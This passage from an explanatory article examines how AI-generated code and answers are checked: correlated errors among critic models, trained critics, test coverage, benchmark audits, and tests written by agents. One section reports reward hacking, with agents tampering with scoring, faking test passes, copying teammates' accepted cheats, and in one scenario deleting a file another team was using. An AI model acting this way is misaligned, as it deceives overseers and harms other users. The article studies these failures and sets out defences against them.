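*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate the critics' accuracy from their independence. If two critics each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one critic with another that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, using a more accurate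 critic prevents more shared errors than using a less similar one.

In their measurements of 15 open models, pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36 and pairs from different families 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was almost the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. These figures are for probes, simple classifiers that predict a verdict from a model's internal activity, so they may not carry over to written verdicts. The models also judged fixed claims, not each other's answers.

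Written verdicts may differ more between families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, with an average of 0.36. The number of independent votes that $n$ such judges are worth is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which gives 2.6 for the 21 judges. At this correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.8 votes. The panel still did better than any single judge. In Kohli's tests, which gave a similar number of effective votes, it did not. On one dataset, Kohli found that the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel of nine only 77.7%, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it.

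More accurate models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong options would tempt any reader. When one model's answers were used as the answer key for the others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than that one, especially those from the same company.

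Evidence from newer models is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check agents' work against lists of criteria. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was strict on the coding tasks and often treated optional conditions as requirements. An overlap can't be compared directly with a correlation, since even independent critics share some errors, but these three models clearly tend to make different errors.

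Some errors shared by different critics may come from the specification. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model built to decide whether work meets a criterion. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper suggests, as one possible reason, that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, changing the critic would not fix these errors, but clarifying the criteria might.

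Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept just the false claim, which is as consistent as accepting just the true one.

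### Critics trained for the job

A developer can also train a model to be a critic. An early example is OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote criticisms of code. To train it, people inserted bugs into programs and then compared models' criticisms of those programs, so they knew at least one fault that a good criticism should mention. OpenAI scored CriticGPT by whether it caught bugs and whether people preferred its criticisms to others. It caught many bugs, but it also reported some that did not exist.

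OpenHands, which makes an open platform for coding agents, trained a critic on records of real work (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*). The team started with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained it on about 150,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent said it had finished. Few segments came with a clear sign of success. For about 4%, the team could calculate code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged change. To learn from the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 label every segment for 24 features, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the request or skipped testing, or whether the user came back frustrated. The critic learned to predict both these labels and code survival.

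The team scored the critic by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The critic reached 0.69 on real work, which is useful but far from reliable. A version trained only on benchmark tasks, where tests determined success, scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose the best of eight attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, it chose a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. The choice makes no difference on the rest of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the overall gain is about five percentage points. The version of the critic trained on benchmark tasks chose a successful attempt only 45.6% of the time.

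Training can also make a critic work well for only one generator. A version trained only on code survival improved the choice among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 7.0 points, but made it 8.1 points worse than random for Claude Opus 4.5. With the 24 features added, the gains were 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The critic's main practical advantage is speed, since it takes about a second per segment and o3 takes 17. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes using it during live sessions to decide whether an agent should stop or try again.

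This critic doesn't run anything itself, but it reads the whole record of the agent's work, including the output of any commands and tests. A failed test in that record is outside evidence, which the critic has only if the agent chose to run the test.

### What reading cannot supply

A fresh context removes material that might anchor the critic, and a different model may have learned things the generator did not. Neither gives the critic information about the answer beyond what is already in its input or its training. In Lu and colleagues' study, critics helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where a careful reader can find the mistake in the answer itself. They helped less with questions that depend on knowledge, just as filtering had barely helped on Natural Questions.

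Sometimes the missing evidence is in the input, but the critic has not looked closely enough. Jin and colleagues tried a more specific check on medical images. When a model's second attempt disagreed with its first answer, they turned the disagreement into a narrow question about something visible in the image. The same model answered that question in a new context, without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule then decided which answer the observation supported. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the critic had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. The check was useful because it made the model look at the image again for something specific.

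The evidence needed to check a citation is usually in another document. Song used fresh sessions to review drafts of the *Cross-Context Review* paper itself. One session found 15 errors, including numbers that disagreed between the abstract and the tables. Another, focused on the references, found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries. Yet the first published version still cited *Self-Correction Bench* for figures showing that the blind spot grew from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks became more complex. Song checked each citation against its source and found that *Self-Correction Bench* contains no such figures.

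## What does it show when code passes its tests?

Running a program gives a critic evidence that reading the code cannot. Passing a test shows that the program behaved as the test asserts on one input and in one environment (the operating system, language version and libraries on the machine). We can only infer that the program also works on other inputs, and how safe that inference is depends on the choice of tests. Tests that people write, or that come with an existing project, have well-documented faults, and tests that an agent writes for its own code have additional ones.

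### One function and four tests

The Gregorian calendar has a leap year every four years, except that a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A generator that forgets the exception might write this function, shown with four tests:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2000) == True
assert is_leap(1900) == False
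```

The function passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, because it returns True for 1900. Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help. The simple rule gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so the faulty function would pass a separate test for each of those 199 years.

Developers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Here a single test runs the program's only line, so line coverage is 100%. The fault is a missing condition, which line coverage can't reveal because it counts only lines that exist.

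Tests from an existing project have one advantage over invented examples because someone wrote them for a real change. SWE-bench, the benchmark behind SWE-bench Verified, takes its tasks from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The initial failure matters because a test that already passed on the old code would not be evidence of a fix. The second set passes before the fix and should still pass afterward, which checks whether the fix has broken something else. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests.

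### Thin coverage and repeated attempts

When a wrong program passes its tests, it is usually because no test covers the case it gets wrong. In 2023 the EvalPlus project added many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP to create HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the larger suites that Stroebl and colleagues used.

Thin coverage does more damage when the generator has many attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 independent attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, where an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. (They call this share "coverage", which has nothing to do with the coverage of a test suite.)

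That way of counting assumes that no wrong patch passes the tests. Suppose a model can't solve an issue, but one in 100 of its wrong patches passes the issue's tests. With 250 independent attempts, the chance that at least one wrong patch passes is $1 - 0.99^{250}$, or 92%. The chance would usually be lower in practice because real attempts often repeat the same mistake. Still, some of the rise from 15.9% to 56% may come from wrong patches.

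Extra attempts don't help when the check rejects the right answer. Brown and colleagues also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems. Llama 3 70B still was not marked correct on every problem, because one of the reference answers was wrong.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove faulty tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people judging each one, and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

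| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests accept only one implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code so that it takes type hints into account. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The task description doesn't mention the function, so a correct patch that organises the code differently fails. Another task comes from a change that fixed three issues in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

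The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 kept failing, so the audit would have included few with overly lenient tests, which make a task easier.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. All the frontier models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. A pass on a public benchmark may therefore reflect what the model saw in training, though this hardly matters to someone who only needs working code.

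OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. This audit did look for lenient tests. Thin test coverage was the fault engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Agents may be worse at noticing a missing test than an unfair one, although the engineers also reported more faults in general.

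The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. A high score therefore doesn't show that the tests are sound.

### Flaky tests and faulty test runs

A flaky test gives different results on the same code, for example because it depends on timing or a network connection. Small failure rates add up over a large suite. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct program fails the suite 18% of the time.

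Osmani (2026) warns in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that flaky tests train an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code. Rerunning the suite until it passes also weakens the check, because a program with a fault that makes it fail nine runs out of ten has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. A harness can avoid this by running the suite several times on code known to work and setting aside any test whose result varies.

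The software that runs the tests can also fail. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Even from the reviewed set, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 tasks that the research organisation validated on its own machines.

In the `get_annotation` example, a patch without that function causes an error when the test file loads, so none of the file's tests run. A harness that reports only "failed" makes this look the same as a wrong result. The opposite fault, counting a run with no tests as a success, appeared in the gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired. Two trial runs can expose both problems before an agent starts work. The suite should fail on the old code and pass on a reference solution, if there is one.

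### Fit to merge

A project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge, may reject a patch even if it passes every test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers would not accept.

Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing who had written them. Most of the patches had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. That adjustment was large, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had merged. Some of the AI patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others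 broke other code or did not fix the issue. The newest agents in the comparison date from 2025, and none had a chance to respond to the reviewer's comments as a human contributor would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built its benchmark FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse any patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score over all the criteria.

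The grading combines external checks with a model's judgement. Programs run the tests, build the project, check its style and limit which files a patch may change. One model reads the patch to judge its quality, and another adapts the tests to the patch before they run, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because of a function's name. That would help in the `get_annotation` case, but a wrong patch could pass if the model changed more than superficial details in the tests.

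In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a patch with a fault that no test of the program's output could find. The patch had to send every warning in a C++ program through one new function. For warnings of several lines, Opus used the function only for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The output is the same either way, but if a developer later changes the function to write somewhere else, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The patch failed because the maintainer had made sending every warning through the function a blocking criterion.

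Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more blocking criteria. Many concern what the company calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the code. If a request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough patch fixes both. A test written only for the reported case would pass without the second fix. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in Cognition's comparison at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks also require larger changes, so the stricter criteria explain only part of these drops.

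These scores are not merge rates, because a patch that passes all the blocking criteria can still lose points on the others. The share of acceptable patches is at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

Merged code isn't a perfect standard either. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found cases the merged version handled wrongly. In one audit, an agent discovered a security vulnerability.

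### End-to-end, property-based and differential tests

An end-to-end test operates the whole program as a user would. For an online shop, it might sign up, put an item in the basket, check out and look for the confirmation page. Suppose the payment form never loads, so the order button stays disabled. A unit test of the function that adds up prices still passes, but the end-to-end test stops at the checkout, and a screenshot can show the agent where.

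*Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends end-to-end tests for a team that can have only one kind of test, because they are hard to pass with code that doesn't work. This advice comes from practice and isn't backed by measurements. End-to-end tests are also slower and flakier than unit tests, so Osmani suggests writing a small number that cover the most important tasks. An end-to-end test that only checks for the confirmation page would still pass if the order total were wrong.

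A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to look for an exception. For a sorting function, a test with the Python library Hypothesis might look like this:

```
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert len(ys) == len(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

The first assertion checks that sorting doesn't change the number of elements, and the second checks that no element is larger than the next. If `my_sort` drops repeated values, it still passes an example test on [3, 1, 2], but Hypothesis soon generates a list with a repeated value, and the first assertion fails. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler failing input, such as [0, 0], which makes the fault easier to see.

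The rule can have gaps too. A function that returned the right number of zeros would satisfy both assertions, so the test should also check that the two lists contain the same elements. Other common rules are that decoding an encoded value gives back the original, that an account balance never becomes negative, and that running a data migration twice has the same effect as running it once. Osmani argues for using such rules with agents because the inputs a library generates aren't based on the assumptions of the agent that wrote the code.

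A differential test runs a new program and a trusted old one on the same inputs and compares the results. It suits rewrites and migrations, where the behaviour should stay the same, and nobody has to work out the expected values. Testers need to remove harmless differences, such as extra spaces, before comparing the results, and Osmani recommends keeping a list of intended changes.

The leap-year function, for example, can be checked against Python's `calendar.isleap`, which is reliable. The two disagree on 75 of the years from 1 to 9999. A test on 100 random years from that range has a 53% chance of including at least one of those 75, while a test on 1,000 random years misses all of them only about once in 1,900 times.

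The source of the inputs matters as much as their number. Osmani also suggests using a sample of real users' requests. If all the dates in those requests fall between 1901 and 2099, even a million requests will not reveal the fault.

A differential test also treats the old program's mistakes as correct. Microsoft Excel counts 1900 as a leap year because an earlier spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, did. The faulty function's answer for 1900 would therefore pass a comparison with Excel.

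### Passing the tests without doing the task

The wrong programs discussed so far were honest mistakes, but a model can also pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training that rewards a model for passing checks can encourage this behavior. Reported rates vary with the model, the instructions, and what each study counts as cheating.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. These are some of the rates that the two sources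 give:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The definition covers more than gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table therefore doesn't show the share of passing programs that are fraudulent. Small differences near the top may also be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the first and last models is far too large to be chance.

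*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as cheating on a task to pass an automated check. It reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. That wording may have raised the rate, because an agent could take it to mean that passing the tests was the task.

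Seeing a teammate cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The effect carried over to a new problem with no shared record, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

A harness with several generators should therefore reject a cheat and also remove it from the shared record, where the other generators could still see it. Revision loops often put a generator's own failed attempts into its next prompt. This might have a similar effect, but Vaid's experiments looked at teammates' work, not the generator's own.

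Cheating rates measured on easy tasks may also underestimate cheating on hard ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests agents that use tools, found that some models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. This may be because the models could no longer solve the tasks honestly.

### Held-out tests and write protection

The usual remedies are to hide some of the tests from the generator and deny it write access to all of them. Hidden, or held-out, tests catch programs that work only on the visible examples. Denying write access ensures that the code is judged by the tests people wrote. FrontierCode's grader does both by adding its test files to the project for the grading run and removing them afterwards.

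Closing such openings can prevent most cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment reduced the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without lowering the task success rate. These figures imply that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

The evidence for held-out tests is less favourable, at least as a way of detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. It compared held-out tests, a model that judged the work, and a program that detected edits to the test files. The judging model was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little.

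In this rare case, a model's judgement did better than an external check, but the two had slightly different tasks. A program that fails a held-out test may be a cheat or an honest mistake, and the test result doesn't show which. A critic that only has to accept or reject programs doesn't need that distinction, because it should reject both. However, held-out tests don't catch a cheat that happens to give the right results on the hidden inputs, and they can have the same gaps as the visible tests. If every hidden test of the leap-year function used a year between 1901 and 2099, the faulty version would pass those too.

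Held-out tests also lose their value when the harness uses them for feedback. If a revision loop reports that `is_leap(1900)` should be False, the generator can add a special case for 1900 and pass, while the function remains wrong for 1800 and 2100. The harness can avoid this by sending back results only from the visible tests and running the held-out tests once, after the last revision.

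## Can an agent write the tests that judge its work?

Many tasks come without tests, so coding agents often write their own. Such a test is only partly an external check, because a program runs the test but a model chose the expected values. Current models can write useful tests, but not reliably. Their tests often reject correct work, which in a revision loop can be worse than having no test.

### Why writing a check is harder than applying one

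An agent writing a median function needs to find only one solution that works. A test for median functions has to accept every correct solution, whether it sorts the list, calls a library or repeatedly discards the largest and smallest values, and reject every incorrect one. The test's author must therefore separate what the task requires from what one particular solution happens to do. Judging a single function doesn't require thinking about the alternatives.

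*Judging Is Not Enumerating* compares judging programs with writing tests for them, using the 164 Python problems of HumanEval+. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters judged 1,560 correct programs and 904 wrong ones by reading them, and separately wrote a test suite for each problem from its description. As judges, the models reached an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90. Their test suites rejected 94 to 98% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct ones. A suite that rejects nearly everything will also reject most wrong programs, so the high rejection rate is not a sign of careful testing.

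Most of the trouble came from wrong expected values. Of 164 suites that the 14-billion-parameter model wrote, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution because an assertion failed, while only 9% crashed. Suppose a model writes this test for the median function:

```
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 3
```

The input is well chosen, because a list of even length exposes the fault in the earlier example. But the test expects the wrong value. The correct median is 2.5, so the test accepts the faulty function and rejects every correct one.

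The researchers repaired such tests by running the reference solution and replacing each wrong expected value with the value it returned. The share of suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected 95% of wrong programs. So the model chose inputs well but often got the expected results wrong. Every suite that still rejected the reference solution required an error for some input that the description never mentioned.

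Models do much better when the task states an explicit rule. In another experiment, they received a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The smallest Qwen model scored 0.26 when it listed the words that fit and 0.60 when it judged each word separately. It scored 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a short program, which the researchers then ran. If a rule defines the acceptable answers, a developer who needs a list of them should therefore ask the model to write that rule as code. A test suite is harder to write because the model has to work out the expected behaviour from a prose description.

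These models were small and answered without reasoning first. Reasoning helped one of two stronger models on a subset of 80 problems. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's test suites accepted 79% of correct programs, up from 49%. GPT-5.1's accepted 32%, down from 39%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### The same misreading in the patch and the test

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a test that misses a bug. A function fails only on an empty list. The agent overlooks this, patches the function for other lists, and tests it with one of those. The patch passes and the agent stops, but the bug is still there. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it may use non-empty lists in all of them.

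In a similar case, an agent was fixing a real issue in Django, a Python web framework. The code had to raise an error if an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The agent's first patch checked the type only `if real_apps`. Python treats an empty list as false, so an empty list skipped the check. Another agent's test called the code with an empty list and exposed the mistake. The first agent then fixed it by changing the condition to `if real_apps is not None`.

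When the harness leaves testing up to the agent, the amount of testing varies widely and seems to matter little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8% of them. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because these are different models, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the tests. The team therefore also prompted four models to write more or fewer new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not significant for any model.

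That experiment probably understates the effect of testing, because the models did not always follow the new instruction, and an agent that writes no new test files can still run the project's existing tests. The test files the models wrote also contained more print statements than assertions, so the model often had to judge the result itself.

### Agreement between generated programs and tests

An early way to use unreliable tests was to generate many of them, along with many programs, and look for agreement. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the same model write both. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then submits a program from the highest-scoring group.

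Suppose the task is to return the square of a number, and the model writes three programs and five tests. This version of the paper's example fills in the programs and tests for illustration:

| Generated test | `n * n` | `n ** 2` | `n + n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `f(0) == 0` | pass | pass | pass |
| `f(2) == 4` | pass | pass | pass |
| `f(3) == 9` | pass | pass | fail |
| `f(3) == 6` | fail | fail | pass |
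| `f(1) == 2` | fail | fail | pass |

The program that doubles its input passes four of the five tests, and the two that square it pass only three. But each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, so the squaring programs score 2 × 3 = 6 and the doubling program scores 1 × 4 = 4. The method therefore correctly chooses squaring, even though two of the five tests are wrong.

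With 100 programs per problem, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. Choosing the largest group of programs with the same outputs, without using the expected values, reached only 55.1% on HumanEval, so the expected values helped despite their errors. On CodeContests, where the model rarely wrote a correct program, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

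The method assumes that the model draws programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. The second assumption fails when several programs misread the task in the same way. If the model had written one more program that doubled its input, the wrong group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8 and won.

Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) ran it with up to 500 generated tests per problem on HumanEval+, but cut this to 100 for longer problems because generating the tests took so much compute. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard bad tests when there is no reference solution. A misreading shared by the programs and the tests could presumably mislead this method too.

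### A separate agent for the tests

Tao and colleagues divide the work between a test agent and a repair agent. The test agent receives the issue and the buggy code but never sees the repair agent's work. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and a short contract. The contract names the public function or workflow under test, the input, the expected result, and the evidence in the issue for that result. It must also list plausible readings of the issue that the agent rejected and details that it deliberately left untested.

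The harness then runs the test on the buggy code, where it must fail, just as SWE-bench's own tests for a fix must. The failure must come from the code's behaviour, not from a missing library or a mistake in the command. The test agent has five attempts to meet this condition. If it never does, the harness keeps the repair agent's first patch and skips the revision loop.

Once a test qualifies, the harness freezes it, and the repair agent can change only the source code. The harness runs the test on the first patch. If the patch fails, the harness returns the test's output but not its code, and the agent can make up to five revisions. The harness submits the first patch that passes. The agent can also submit a failing patch if it concludes that the test is wrong. If the fifth revision fails, the harness submits it anyway. The official hidden tests then determine whether the submitted patch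 solved the issue.

In one case, the documentation tool Sphinx garbled the parameter type `dict(str, str)` because it split the text at the space after the comma. The repair agent first edited an unrelated parser. The test's output showed the garbled text next to the correct version, and within two revisions the agent found and fixed the right parser. It left its unnecessary first edit in place, and no test failed because of it.

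A test that fails on the buggy code can still be wrong. If its expected value is wrong, it usually fails on both the buggy code and the correct fix. The researchers therefore also ran each test on the reference fix, without telling either agent the result. The test failed before the fix and passed after it for 22.2% of issues with Qwen3.5 35B and 87.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol. *REAgent* (2026) used a similar standard and found that 13% of tests from a plain prompt were correct, compared with 23 to 46% from its own method.

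### When generated tests help and when they hurt

The main experiment used Qwen3.5 35B as the repair agent on SWE-bench Verified and varied the source of the tests. The researchers also trained versions of the model for each role. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the tests | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test, first patch only | 61.2 | 68.3 |
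| Original Qwen | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official tests for the fix | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Tests from the original Qwen model made the repair agent worse, while tests from GPT-5.6 Sol made it better. This fits the earlier calculation for revision loops, in which false rejections give the generator a chance to break correct answers. The loss was only 3.9 points even though most of Qwen's tests were bad, perhaps because many tests never qualified and the agent could ignore a rejection. Even with feedback from the official tests, the original repair agent failed on 30.6% of the tasks.

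The experiment shows that the quality of the tests matters, but not how much the separation contributes, because it had no condition in which the repair agent wrote the binding test itself. Tao and colleagues stress that separate agents can still share a misreading, since models often make the same errors. But using the same model for both roles isn't necessarily a problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol as both test agent and repair agent, the share of solved tasks rose from 81.5% to 85.7%.

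On SWE-bench Pro, the same pairing raised the result only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the official tests raised it to 73.4%. The researchers suggest that the generated tests covered too little. Each submission targets a single behaviour, but the median task on SWE-bench Pro has three official tests for the fix (the average is 14.4), compared with one on SWE-bench Verified (the average is 3.0). The researchers did not separate this explanation from other differences between the benchmarks. Unfair official tests could be another cause, since OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. If an official test checks for something the description omits, the repair agent can learn about it from the test's output, but a test agent that has only the description can't anticipate it.

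Training made Qwen a much better test writer. It first learned from 5,000 examples of a stronger model's work, which raised the share of correct tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of examples brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to 62.2% by rewarding tests that failed on the buggy code, passed on the reference fix, and distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. All the training was in Python. The test agent did about as well in Rust (66.7%) and C++ (58.3%), but much worse in C (26.1%) and Java (2.4%).

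With both roles trained, the system solved 72.6% of the tasks, 11.4 points more than the original repair agent without tests. Better first patches account for 7.1 of those points and the test feedback for 4.3. The full system also uses more computation, and the researchers did not compare it with a system that used the same amount in another way. Revision took an average of 13 extra steps in the 120 runs that needed it. Those steps don't include writing the test, which took 40 model calls in each of two examples that the researchers describe in detail.

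Generated tests can also be too lenient. In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a separate agent used facts from documentation and the web to write tests for tasks in fields such as finance, health and software. On a sample of 15 tasks, a model rated these tests as covering 88.9% of what the official tests were meant to check. Yet across 84 tasks, their results agreed with the official ones only 60.7% of the time. The generated tests passed 33 of the 41 attempts that earned any official reward, but also 25 of the 43 that earned none. A test can have the right purpose, such as checking a number's accuracy, but use the wrong value or too wide a tolerance.

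Allowing more rounds of revision against such tests did not help. On a set of social reasoning tasks, the average score was 82.7% with a limit of three rounds, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that the work increasingly fit the generated tests instead of the task. The differences are small, but a decline is likely when a loop relies on an imperfect check.

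### Checks that reject everything

*VerifierBench* tests how well agents write checks for a wider range of work. Its 222 tasks involve calling tools, changing the state of a simulated service such as a bank or shop, or repairing code. For each task, an agent writes a check using the same instructions and environment that a solver would receive. The 4,993 hidden cases used to test these checks include a reference solution for each task, other valid solutions, ordinary mistakes, and attacks that exploit gaps in a check or fake signs of success.

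The researchers ran 19 models in the same harness. These are some of the results, averaged over tasks:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 4.0% |

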